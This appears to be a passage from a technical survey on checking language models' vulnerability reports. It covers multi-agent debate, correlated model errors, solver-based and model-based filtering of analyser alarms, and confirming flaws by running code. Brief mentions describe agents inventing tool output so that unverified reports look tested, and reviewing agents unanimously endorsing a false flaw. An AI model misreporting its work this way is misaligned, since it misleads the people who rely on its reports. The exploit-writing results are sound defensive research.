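The best evidence for debate comes from *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its system, ReasonVul, gives three agents different ways of reasoning instead of opposing sides. One applies general security rules, another compares the code with past bugs, and the third starts from a hypothetical attack and works backwards to a cause. If their verdicts differ, each agent reads the others' arguments and either rebuts them or changes its verdict. If they still disagree after two rounds, ReasonVul labels the function safe.

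On PrimeVul's pairs, ReasonVul had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%. The best of its three agents, which generates hypothetical attacks, had a recall of 62% and a false positive rate of 38% on its own. The full system found many more flaws with hardly any more false alarms, which a lower threshold for reporting flaws can't explain. But a false positive rate of 40% is far too high for ordinary projects, where most functions are safe.

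Peng and colleagues also report that debate resolved 389 of 542 disagreements correctly (72%), compared with about 9% for majority voting. The 9% figure is hard to believe because the verdicts are yes or no, so always siding with the minority would have been right about 91% of the time, more often than debate. Their results on a separate validation set are more plausible, with 55% of verdicts correct after voting and 62.5% after two rounds of debate.

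ReasonVul got worse with more than two rounds of argument, and VulTrial did best with one. In VulTrial's first round, the code author accepted 1.7 claims for each one it refuted, and by the third round it accepted three. The security researcher often dropped a claim after the author disputed it. Neither saw any new code, so these changes came from the other side's arguments.

A false claim is most dangerous when it persuades a model to stop looking for a flaw. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gave models notes about particular operations in a function, some true and some false. When the notes on vulnerable functions falsely stated that a check existed, the accuracy of one DeepSeek model fell from 75% to 64%. It cleared ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught only one that it had previously cleared. Notes that falsely reported a missing check didn't lower any model's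 accuracy. They led the model to the operation, where it found the check.

Some of the tested models were unaffected by the false assurances, mainly because they labelled most code vulnerable anyway. For the others, a defender that falsely reports a length check could do more harm than a prosecutor that misses one. This is another reason to require the judge to quote any guard it relies on.

### Why three critics can be as wrong as one

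Suppose each of three critics misses 20% of false reports, and a report survives only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of false reports survive (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same reports, 20% survive, as with one critic. Real critics fall in between. If they behave identically on half of the false reports and independently on the rest, 10.4% survive, thirteen times as many as under full independence.

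Models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, so better critics may also be less independent. Some pairs with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to almost every question they both got wrong.

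In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

Both studies used exam-like questions, so their figures don't carry over directly to code review. When the only possible verdicts are "true" and "false", two critics that are both wrong about a report necessarily agree, so a second critic helps only if it is wrong about different reports. Song's data offers some indirect evidence on this. Of the planted errors found by at least one of two sessions, both sessions found 52% when they used the same model and 37% to 46% when they used different models. Changing the model made the sessions somewhat more independent, but far from fully so.

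Discussion between models can reinforce an error they share. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts another's wrong answer more readily when it was likely to make the same mistake itself. If two models both wrongly expect a null check after some call, the second is more likely to accept the first one's report that the check is missing.

The voting rule can also change how readily a system reports flaws without improving its judgement. *MultiVer* (2026) combined four agents and reported any flaw that at least one of them found. Recall rose from 66% for the security agent alone to 83%, but the false positive rate reached 85%. The ensemble in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) required 70% of the votes, which reduced false positives on patched code but missed more flaws.

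### A critic from another family

If models from one developer make the same mistakes, a critic model from another developer might catch them. Wang (2026), in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, had three copies of DeepSeek-V3 review each function from different angles. The much smaller Qwen3-8B then read the code and all three reviews and could overrule them. On 132 vulnerable and 130 safe functions from the Juliet collection, the critic raised precision from 52.6% to 62.9%, and recall was 100%. These figures imply that false reports fell from 119 to 78.

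Removing a third of the false reports without losing a flaw is a good result, but the DeepSeek models had flagged more than 90% of the safe functions, so there were many false reports to remove. Wang also didn't try another copy of DeepSeek as the critic, so the improvement may come from having any critic at all.

On code written by Claude Opus 4.6, Song compared reviews by a new session of the same model with reviews by GPT-5.4, a model from another family. Claude had a precision of 47% and a recall of 37%, while GPT-5.4 had 36% and 40%, so GPT-5.4 raised more false alarms. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-5.4 also saw the original request and Song didn't test the difference for significance. One review by each model found 57% of all planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. This is a reason to search with several models, but not to let one model reject another's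 reports.

A model that is good at finding flaws isn't necessarily good at rejecting false reports either. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tested 27 models on finding known flaws and on reporting nothing in projects where those flaws had been repaired. GPT-5.5 was the best at finding flaws but comparatively prone to false alarms on repaired projects. GPT-5 Nano made few reports and found few of the flaws. Some of IBM's Granite models also reported little, but possibly only because they hadn't really attempted the task.

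### Refute-or-Promote

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the most elaborate use of critics on real software. Over 31 days, Agarwal ran agents on seven targets, including the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and wolfSSL, the file-system library libfuse and the C++ standard. Most critics were told to disprove claims rather than weigh them. Agarwal cites an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which model judges accepted 96% of valid answers but recognised fewer than 25% of invalid ones, so a critic asked to weigh a claim neutrally is likely to agree too often.

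At least three "hunters" searched different parts of a project. Each hunter had its own background material, such as past flaws or a list of recently changed code, and had to give a reason why its candidate flaw might not be exploitable. The candidate then went through four stages.

| Stage | Agents arguing for the flaw | Critics | What the critics see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one | two | the claim only, without the supporting argument |
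| B | two, one of them starting fresh | three | one sees the full record, one only the claim, and a stronger model a selected summary |
| C | – | a practical test, then agents that challenge the severity | the surviving candidate |
| D | – | one or more from another model family | a short summary and the relevant entry points in the code |

A candidate passed stage A only if no critic refuted it from the code and its supporter described a plausible attack. The critics got different amounts of information so that they wouldn't all follow the same line of argument. To justify this, Agarwal cites a study by Kraidia and colleagues in which one persuasive agent could override a majority. Agarwal also cites Song's earlier result about new sessions, but Song's corrected analysis no longer supports it.

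The critics rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates (79%). Stage A removed about 63% of them, and stage B about 42% of the remainder. By those figures, the last two stages rejected almost nothing, though Agarwal credits the outside critic alone with about five rejections. The numbers don't quite add up because the totals merge several rounds of searching for some projects. In wolfSSL and the colour-management library lcms2, the two projects that used the finished procedure, the critics rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

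A high rejection rate does not establish high precision, because critics could reject most reports at random. Agarwal lists security outcomes that include four CVEs, eight merged fixes without a CVE and at least one compliance problem under private disclosure. These account for only about a third of the roughly 36 surviving candidates. The others may also be real, but outsiders have no similar evidence for them.

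### Ten reviewers and a flaw that didn't exist

The campaign's most instructive case was a failure in the first search of OpenSSL, which involved more than 80 agents. Ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed a padding oracle in the code for encrypted messages. A padding oracle is a program whose responses reveal whether a decrypted message has the correct filler bytes. The agents had in mind Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack, in which someone sends many altered messages and gradually works out the secret from the responses.

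The agents' argument went roughly like this:

1. If the padding of an altered message is valid, OpenSSL extracts the real key for the contents.
2. If the padding is invalid, OpenSSL continues with a wrong key.
3. The two cases lead to different responses, so an attacker can tell them apart.

The first step is wrong because valid padding yields the real key only for the original message. An altered message yields a wrong key whether or not its padding is valid, so the later integrity check fails either way. The attacker sees the same response in both cases and learns nothing. A test on a compiled copy of OpenSSL, run in a new session, confirmed this.

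All ten reviewers had accepted the same false premise. If each had even a 50% chance of missing it, independently of the others, all ten would miss it about one time in a thousand. Their errors were almost certainly connected, though one case can't show whether the cause was shared training, a shared description of the flaw or both. This failure happened before the procedure was finished, and it led Agarwal to make the test in stage C compulsory.

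Something similar happened in wolfSSL, where three agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about byte order. A stronger model from the same family, starting without their reasoning, corrected it, so fresh context or greater ability was enough in this case. In libfuse, however, a model from another family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that the first family had approved.

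Agarwal concludes that unanimity among critics alone shouldn't raise confidence. This goes further than the evidence, which is a few memorable failures with no count of how often unanimous critics were right. A better rule would be to give little extra weight to a tenth vote from the same model on the same information.

The study can't show which parts of the procedure work. One person ran it, chose the targets and sometimes overruled the agents, in one case to keep a real flaw that the critics had unanimously rejected. For most rejections, Agarwal judged afterwards which stage was responsible, and no second person checked those judgments. Agarwal also never removed a stage to see what would change, and the procedure changed during the campaign.

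### Giving the critic something to check against

A critic works best when it can check a claim against something besides the first model's argument. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (2026) describes a search for flaws in the software at the centre of mobile phone networks. One agent proposed flaws, and a second checked each claim and the code against the network's technical specification. The second agent reduced the false reports from 62 to 19 and raised precision from 37% to 65%. Recall stayed at 68% (15 of 22 known flaws).

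The study didn't test a second agent without the specification, so part of the improvement may again come from the extra review. Still, the reduction was much larger than in most of the debates, and the second agent dismissed no known flaws. For `save_name`, the equivalent would be to give the critic `handle_request` or the documented 31-character limit along with the claim.

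## How far can static analysis confirm or refute a report?

The critic in the phone-network study worked well because it could check each claim against a technical specification. Static analysis can also supply facts to check against, such as which functions call `save_name` and which conditions lead to the copy. An analyser can check flaws that a model reports, or a model can sort alarms that an analyser raises, and people often confuse the two. Most of the results below come from sorting alarms, so they apply only indirectly to a model's own reports.

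### Checking one report with a solver

Suppose a model reports that a network user can overflow the name field through `handle_request`. A checking program could proceed like this:

1. Extract the claim. The source is `input`, the path runs from `handle_request` to `save_name`, and the sink is `strcpy`.
2. Confirm that the code exists. `handle_request` must call `save_name` and pass it `input`, and `save_name` must contain the copy. A report that relies on an invented caller fails here.
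3. Collect the branch conditions. The program reaches the copy only if it didn't take the early `return`, so the length is not greater than 31.
4. Add what the flaw requires. The string and its final zero byte must need more than 32 bytes.
5. Ask a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, whether all of these can hold at once.

For Z3, a widely used solver, the last three steps look like this:

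```python
from z3 import *

length = Int("length")
s = Solver()
s.add(length >= 0)
s.add(Not(length > 31))    # the early return was not taken
s.add(length + 1 > 32)     # the copy leaves the field
print(s.check())           # unsat
```

The conditions require a length of at most 31 and at least 32. No number satisfies both, so Z3 prints `unsat` ("unsatisfiable"), and the overflow can't happen on this path. If the programmer had mistakenly written `> 32` in the length check, Z3 would print `sat` and could supply the solution, a length of 32. A name of that length needs 33 bytes, so the report would be true, and a tester could use such a name to check it.

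An `unsat` result refutes the claim for only one path, so a second caller would need its own query. A `sat` result is even weaker, because it means only that the listed conditions don't rule the flaw out, and the list may be incomplete.

The solver also checks only the formula, which may not match the program. In `log_user`, the claimed null pointer requires `verbose` to be false at the first `if` and true at the second, which is impossible for a local variable that doesn't change. But if `verbose` were a global variable that `count_visit` could modify, the formula would need a separate variable for each test. If it had only one, the solver would wrongly refute a real flaw.

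Checking that the reported code exists may catch few errors in small programs. In a preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool*, a DeepSeek model explained step by step what short Python programs would do. All 337 of its claims about control and data flow were correct. Its few mistakes concerned values during execution, such as the length of a string or the number of times a loop ran. Large projects are harder. The report on Vim, for example, joined Haiku and Windows functions into one path.

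### LLM4PFA: the model writes the conditions

In real code, the difficult part is collecting the conditions, because they depend on values that other functions set. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*, give this part to a language model and leave the solving to Z3. Their system, LLM4PFA, starts from an analyser's alarm, which already names the source, the sink and the chain of calls between them. It goes through the chain one function at a time:

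1. It uses the control flow to find the conditions that matter. Some must hold for the program to reach the next call or the sink, and others must fail because they lead to an early exit.
2. The model works out which values the variables and called functions in these conditions can have. It can fetch the body of a called function, and then the functions that one calls, for up to five rounds.
3. The model translates the conditions into a Z3 script. If the solver finds them unsatisfiable, LLM4PFA discards the alarm. Otherwise it carries what it has learned about the arguments into the next function.

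One false alarm from CodeQL concerned a pointer in the Linux kernel. This sketch keeps the relevant logic:

```c
bool connected = false, md = false;
if (tun_info) {
    connected = true;
    md = true;
}
/* about 65 lines with many other conditions */
if (connected && md)
    read_from(tun_info);
```

CodeQL falsely warned that `tun_info` might be null at the last line. If it is null, both flags stay false and the program skips that line. In another false alarm, the null check was inside `skb_unref`, which returns false for a null pointer and so makes its caller exit early. A model has to read `skb_unref` to find this check. When the researchers stopped LLM4PFA from looking up such functions, the share of false alarms it removed fell from 71% to 26%.

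The main test used 364 alarms from CodeQL, Infer and Cppcheck on the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the media library Libav. With GPT-4o-mini, LLM4PFA removed 72% of the false alarms about null pointers, 86% of those about buffer overflows and 96% of those about use-after-free. It kept 42 of the 45 real bugs. All 45 were null-pointer bugs, so the test didn't measure how many real overflows or use-after-free bugs the method would discard. Of the null-pointer alarms it kept, 64% were false, compared with about 85% before filtering.

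Z3 can give a wrong answer if it receives the wrong conditions, and LLM4PFA missed one of the real bugs because it had extracted them incorrectly. Errors could also arise because the example in LLM4PFA's translation prompt declares variables as mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. C integers have a fixed size, and unsigned ones wrap round to zero when they exceed it. An attacker may be able to choose two large sizes whose sum wraps to a small number and passes a length check. With unlimited integers, Z3 would report this as impossible and refute a real flaw, unless the script adds the limits of each type.

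### BugLens: conditions in ordinary language

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Haonan Li, Hang Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents BugLens, which also sorts an analyser's alarms. The model describes the conditions in ordinary language and, instead of using a solver, judges whether they rule out the flaw.

BugLens first has the model assume that an attacker fully controls the suspicious value and that no check exists. It discards the alarm if the value would do no harm even under those conditions. For example, an overflow in a kernel timer calculation can be harmless because the comparison that follows is designed to tolerate it. With OpenAI's o3-mini, this stage alone removed 60 of 98 false alarms in one test and none of the 22 real flaws. Without the assumption of full control, the stage discarded five real flaws.

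For the remaining alarms, the model traces the value back towards its source and notes every check on the way. It has to state when each check takes effect, since a function may limit a number only if a certain setting is on. It also has to distinguish a test from a correction, as in these two invented fragments:

```c
/* Test */
size = count + 1;
if (size > 100)
    return;

/* Correction */
size = count + 1;
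if (size > 100)
    size = 100;
```

After the test, `count` is at most 99. The correction only limits `size` to at most 100, so `count` may still be huge, and using it later as an array index is still dangerous. Models often confused the test with the correction, so the researchers added instructions and worked examples on telling them apart and on finding the conditions of a path.

Suture, an analyser for kernel drivers, raised 251 alarms, of which 24 were real. BugLens with o3-mini kept all 24 and only 9 of the 227 false ones, which raised precision from 10% to about 72%. Human reviewers had earlier dismissed four of the 24 real alarms.

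The result depends heavily on the model. The next table covers a subset of 120 alarms, of which 22 are real flaws and 98 are false alarms. Each cell gives the number of real flaws lost, followed by the number of false alarms left.

| Model | One simple question | BugLens without the added guidance | Full BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18; 7 | 10; 1 | 0; 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3; 23 | 7; 7 | 1; 9 |
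| DeepSeek R1 | 5; 42 | 10; 6 | 4; 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6; 24 | 14; 4 | 12; 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1; 51 | 17; 2 | 13; 2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed one real flaw when asked a simple question and 13 when it followed the full procedure. The researchers suspect that some models become overconfident after finding something that looks like a check. They chose o3-mini as their main model because it did best on this task, and designed the guidance after studying the flaws BugLens had missed. The perfect recall is therefore probably optimistic for other code.

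Of ten false alarms that BugLens kept, five came from the analyser's errors about data flow, which BugLens doesn't re-examine. Four others came from the model's errors about C, the hardware or the kernel's conventions.

### Models as filters for an analyser's alarms

This benchmark code, slightly shortened, shows why an analyser can benefit from a model's judgement:

```java
values.add("safe");
values.add(param);          // from the user's request
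values.add("moresafe");
values.remove(0);
String bar = values.get(1);
```

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false alarm from CodeQL. A program removes the first item from a list, which leaves the untrusted value `param` at position 0 and the string `"moresafe"` at position 1. It then sets `bar` to the item at position 1, so `bar` is always harmless. CodeQL tracks that untrusted data entered the list and that `bar` came out of it, but not the positions, so it warns of an SQL injection when the program uses `bar` in a database command. *ZeroFalse* has a model judge such alarms, using a prompt that contains CodeQL's trace from source to sink, the code between the steps, and 10 to 20 rules about the kind of weakness in question.

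They tested ten models on 1,974 alarms from the OWASP Java Benchmark, a synthetic collection, and on 58 alarms from seven real Java projects. What the paper calls recall appears to be the share of false alarms that the model recognised. GPT-5's "recall" of 0.914 on the real projects, for instance, corresponds to 32 of 35 false alarms. On that reading, the published figures give these counts for the real projects:

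| Model | False alarms removed (of 35) | Real flaws discarded (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 |

GPT-5's result is excellent but is based on very few cases. Of the 35 false alarms, 29 came from two projects whose alarms were all false, so GPT-5 could have done well by recognising a few recurring patterns. Performance on the synthetic benchmark was a poor predictor of performance on these projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two best models on the benchmark but removed fewer than a quarter of the false alarms in real code.

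The best evidence from industry comes from *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which uses 433 alarms that the Chinese technology company Tencent's own analyser raised on its advertising software. Developers and a second group of reviewers had judged 328 alarms false and 105 real. The alarms concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero. The ranges below cover four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

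| Method | False alarms removed | Real flaws kept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Question with worked examples | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| LLM4SA | 84–96% | 65–86% |
| LLM4PFA | 94–98% | 75–88% |

LLM4SA gives the model the alarm and a large amount of surrounding code in one prompt. With Claude Opus 4, the basic question removed 26% of false alarms and kept 83% of real flaws, while LLM4PFA removed 94% and kept 88%. If the model had just dismissed more alarms indiscriminately, it would have kept fewer real flaws, so LLM4PFA made it better at distinguishing false alarms from real flaws.

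According to the paper's summary, this removes 94% to 98% of false positives "with high recall". But LLM4PFA discarded 13 of the 105 real flaws with Claude Opus 4 and about 26 with GPT-4o. The researchers say this recall is below the 90% companies expect, and they suggest using LLM4PFA to replace only one of the two rounds of human review.

The alarms were also fairly easy to judge, because the team had excluded records with incomplete code and most of the remaining alarms involved short fragments. Tencent's analyser doesn't follow much context, which is why the fragments were short. In the cases that every method got wrong, the functions had on average about 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than those in the whole dataset.

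### Why these rates don't apply to a model's own reports

An analyser raises an alarm because the code matched a known rule. Its typical mistakes are also known, and include treating an impossible path as possible and failing to recognise a sanitizer. A second tool can target these mistakes, and a language model can check for them fairly independently because it works so differently from the analyser.

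The model that checks a report may share the mistake that produced it. If one model treats a variable named `new` as newly allocated memory, another may well make the same mistake when it writes the conditions for the solver. Z3 would then confirm that a null pointer can reach the next line. The formula would be consistent but rest on a false first premise, like the padding-oracle argument that ten reviewers accepted.

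Models' false reports also have different causes. In the 24-project comparison, far more of Claude Code's false reports came from misclassified operations than from path errors. A feasibility check can't remove a report that wrongly calls `Map.put()` dangerous, because the program can reach that call with untrusted data. It might catch some of the reports where the model missed a guard, if whoever collects the conditions notices the guard.

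LLMSAN comes closer to checking a model's own claims. As Du and colleagues describe it, the model must write out the data-flow path behind its report, and the system then validates properties of that path separately. This at least turns a loose argument into steps that a program or another model can test.

### When a model relies on the analyser's notes

A third option is to give the analyser's findings to the model that reviews the code. This works only if the model detects wrong findings. A bare "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" label is known to shift verdicts, but a model can check a note about a particular line. In October 2026, *Trusting the Tool* tested whether models check such notes, using 16,572 reviews of PrimeVul functions by models from several companies.

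In *Trusting the Tool*, correct notes from the analyser hardly helped. Giving two DeepSeek configurations all the information the analyser could provide about a function raised their accuracy by two percentage points, which is within the range of chance. In ZeroFalse, adding the trace and the rules improved most models' judgement on real projects. One plausible reason for the difference is that a trace across several files helps a model find the relevant code, while the models in *Trusting the Tool* already had the whole function.

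Among the false notes, only assurances that a guard existed did harm. They reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points, with the largest drops for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms about a missing guard even raised one DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%. That model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

When asked in a separate request to check each note against the code, the model rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45% of the true concerns, so using this check to decide which reports to discard would be risky.

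Instructions in the main prompt did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy on vulnerable functions from 64% to 82% in the first test, where the notes were false. On new functions, accuracy rose from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Checking the notes in a separate request first and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. On new functions, this raised accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% for the DeepSeek model. A Qwen model gained six points, which could also be chance.

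The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and the function alone was enough to refute each one. A production analyser's mistakes may be harder to detect. A result such as "no feasible path" is also an assurance, so a pipeline should check the conditions it depends on before a model uses it to dismiss a report.

### One verdict for each case

Tools often group similar findings into one alert. A model that gives one verdict per alert must keep or discard all its findings together. If a program has ten calls to `save_name` and only one lacks a length check, a single verdict produces either nine false positives or a missed flaw. Separate verdicts avoid this problem and can still be combined into one for the whole alert.

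Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*. They used Burp Suite, a scanner that sends test requests to a running web application. Burp is not a static analyser, but the grouping problem is the same. On two deliberately insecure training applications, it reported 91 findings, 70 real and 21 false, and grouped them into about 30 alerts. All the false findings were in about five alerts that also contained real ones.

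| What the model judged | False findings removed (of 21) | Real findings kept (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole alerts, best result for false findings | 9 | 45 |
| Single cases | 10 | 48 |
| Single cases, with a more detailed prompt | 10 | 54 |

The improvement is small, and 21 false findings are too few for a reliable estimate. The detailed prompt removed ten of them, all supposed SQL injections, but it also removed 13 of the 18 real ones. Judging cases one at a time removes a restriction but doesn't make the model better at telling real flaws from false ones.

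Some facts still apply to a whole group. For example, most of CodeQL's null-pointer alarms in Gpac involve certain functions that never return null when used as intended. A reviewer can establish such a fact once, but should check whether it applies to each call.

### What the analyser doesn't know

An analyser can check a claim only if it has an accurate description of the functions involved. Analysers usually come with descriptions of standard functions such as `strcpy`, but often lack them for a project's own functions. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (Agrawal and Ahi, 2025) describes a false alarm in which Semgrep didn't recognise a project function called `sanitize_html` as a sanitizer. *vEcho* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that people maintain the lists of sources and sinks by hand, so the lists fall behind when projects adopt new frameworks.

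When code calls a function that the analyser has no description of, the effect on a report depends on what the analyser assumes about that function. For example, the allocation function `erealloc` ends the program instead of returning null. If the analyser has no description of `erealloc` and assumes that unknown functions can return anything, the solver will find the null-pointer report possible and the false positive will remain. If it assumes that unknown functions are harmless, it may refute true reports. The first, more cautious assumption is better for a filter, but it leaves many false reports in place.

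Missing calls are more dangerous. When a program calls a function through a stored pointer, the analyser may not know which function runs, so it may miss a real route from the source to the sink. A pipeline should treat "no path found" as a refutation only if the analyser has resolved every call that could matter. CodeQL also needs a project that compiles completely, so the Tencent study by Du and colleagues left out IRIS, which depends on CodeQL.

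A model can write the missing descriptions, as in IRIS, or investigate the project itself. vEcho combines alarms from several scanners with an agent that can search the code, look up library versions and record sanitizers it has already found. It found 65% of the flaws in a collection of known Java vulnerabilities, while IRIS found 46%. Its published false positive rate was 60%, compared with 85% for IRIS.

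Function descriptions written by a model need more checking where a mistake would do more damage. If the model wrongly labels a function as a sink, the analyser produces extra reports that someone can examine and reject. Wrongly labelling a function as a sanitizer is worse, because the analyser then silently drops every true report whose data passes through that function.

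## Can running the code settle whether a report is true?

Running the program executes the real functions, so it doesn't need the function descriptions that a static analyser depends on. The usual evidence is a proof of concept, which is an input or test that triggers the reported flaw. For `save_name`, it would be a request with an overlong name.

Running the program also gets the arithmetic right. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic's model found in the networking code of the operating system OpenBSD. The system crashes only if a number in a network packet is both below one limit and above a higher one. This can happen because OpenBSD compares these 32-bit numbers by subtracting them. If the packet's number is far enough from the expected range, the subtraction overflows and both comparisons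 come out true. Most readers would call this impossible, and a solver that assumes unlimited integers would also rule it out.

### Testing a memory error

A memory error doesn't always crash a program. For example, a name that is slightly too long may overwrite bytes that the program never uses again. Testers therefore build the program with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer. It adds a check to each read and write, surrounds objects in memory with forbidden zones, and keeps released memory off limits for a while. At the first forbidden access, it stops the program and prints where the access happened.

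A sound test has several steps, and each rules out a different mistake.

| Step | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|
| Build the real, unchanged program with the detector | The report combines code that no build contains |
| Send an ordinary input | The test setup fails on every input |
| Send the suspect input through an interface that an attacker can reach | A guard stops the input before it reaches the sink |
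| Compare the detector's output with the report | A different flaw caused the crash |
| Apply only the repair and send the same input again | The report names the wrong cause |
| Run the project's own tests | The repair works only by breaking a feature |

The false report on Vim would have failed at the first step, since no build contains both the Haiku and the Windows version of the function. At the repair step, a change that rejects only the exact name used in the test would also stop the crash, so the tester should try names of several lengths.

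The choice of interface matters most for `save_name`. Here are two possible tests:

```c
/* Test A: calls the inner function directly */
save_name(&u, name_with_40_characters);

/* Test B: enters where the request enters */
handle_request(&u, name_with_40_characters);
```

Test A makes AddressSanitizer report an overflow, while test B returns normally because the length check rejects the name. Both tests run real code, but only test B shows what an attacker can do to this program. Test A would be the right one if `save_name` belonged to a library that other programs call directly, unless the library's documentation told callers to limit the name's length.

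### The test that refuted the OpenSSL report

A test can also refute a report of a flaw unrelated to memory. Ten reviewing agents had endorsed a report of a padding oracle in OpenSSL, a flaw that would let an attacker learn a secret from differences between the program's responses. According to Agarwal, a new session then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, and the two that used a wrong key returned identical values.

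The test worked because it checked a prediction of the argument, that valid and invalid padding would produce different results if the oracle existed. They didn't. This refutes the claim about returned values, but a claim that the two cases take different amounts of time would need its own measurement.

The reviewers could have run this test much earlier. Agarwal partly blames the delay on a habit from reviewing the C++ standard, where the agents could only reason about the text. The practical test is now compulsory, and it runs on rented cloud machines when a single workstation isn't enough.

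### How laboratories confirm reports

Google's researchers built this kind of check into their Naptime agent from the start (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). Naptime gives a model a code browser, a Python environment and a debugger, and the program under test is an AddressSanitizer build. When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program crashed.

That separation guards against what Ding and colleagues call tool-use confabulation, where an agent misreads or invents a tool's output. The resulting report looks as if it has been tested when it hasn't, so a crash log in a report is weak evidence until someone else reproduces the crash.

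Naptime grew into Big Sleep, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a flaw in the database engine SQLite. Its developers chose SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a less serious error in it at DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find flaws, prove them with triggering inputs and repair them. According to Google Project Zero (2024), the agent started from a recent change to the code and suspected a related mistake. Its first test failed because the build lacked a module. The agent then switched to a feature that the build contained, and the program crashed.

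The crash came from a slightly different bug than the one the agent had been looking for. The agent explained the cause precisely and wrote an input aimed at it only after the crash. A report based on its earlier description would have been vague and partly wrong, so running the code corrected the diagnosis as well as confirming that something was wrong.

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 concentrate on memory corruption, partly because crashes and AddressSanitizer make such bugs relatively easy to confirm. The model then criticised its remaining findings, removed duplicates and re-ranked them, and people then checked each one. In the later work with Mythos Preview, the model ran each project in an isolated container, tested suspected flaws there, and wrote a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it. Another session of the model judged whether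 the report was "real and interesting".

Anthropic took particular care in checking the first Firefox flaw that Opus 4.6 found. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and two others confirmed it. By the time they had filed the report, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, asked Anthropic to submit them all in bulk, including any it wasn't sure mattered for security.

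Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write that Mozilla confirmed all 112 reports Anthropic eventually sent as true positives, and they credit AddressSanitizer with separating real bugs from hallucinations "perfectly". But Anthropic counts only 22 vulnerabilities among them, so the share of true reports is 100% if any real bug counts and about 20% if only vulnerabilities do. The other 90 weren't necessarily false positives, since Anthropic hadn't claimed that every crash was a security flaw. They show that a crash can prove a bug exists but not that it matters to an attacker.

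Mozilla later built its own system on top of its existing testing tools. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla reports that early trials, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. The new system gives each job a target file and has the model create and run test cases. According to Mozilla, it can find real bugs and dismiss suspected bugs that it can't reproduce.

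Mozilla usually doesn't ask for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access that normal browsing could trigger, Mozilla rates the bug as high severity and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found for one Firefox release, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's standard is more generous than curl's, so the two projects' acceptance figures aren't directly comparable.

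A model may fail to write an exploit because of its own limits rather than because the flaw is harmless, which is a good reason not to demand one. Opus 4.6 turned the Firefox flaws it had found into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, even in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced a working exploit 181 times. Several of those successes may have used the same flaw, so the count doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could use.

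### What OpenAI means by "validated"

OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes how the company's security agent tests a suspected flaw. The agent can extract a small piece of code and fuzz it, running it on many automatically varied inputs. OpenAI considers the best evidence to be a complete proof of concept against a debug build, which is compiled with extra internal checks.

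Tessl's *validation* reproduces the agent's instructions for this stage. The agent first writes up to five criteria that the finding has to meet and identifies the attacker's input, the sink and the preconditions. It then looks for the strongest realistic test. For a memory error, it tries to crash a debug build, then uses a memory-error detector if the crash doesn't appear at once. Other options are a debugger trace, a small test in the project's test suite, and a request through a real interface. The agent should test the original program rather than rewrite the suspicious part.

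If none of these is practical, the agent may read the code instead, but it must record what it tried and what remains unproven. A missing service or a failed build doesn't count as evidence against the report.

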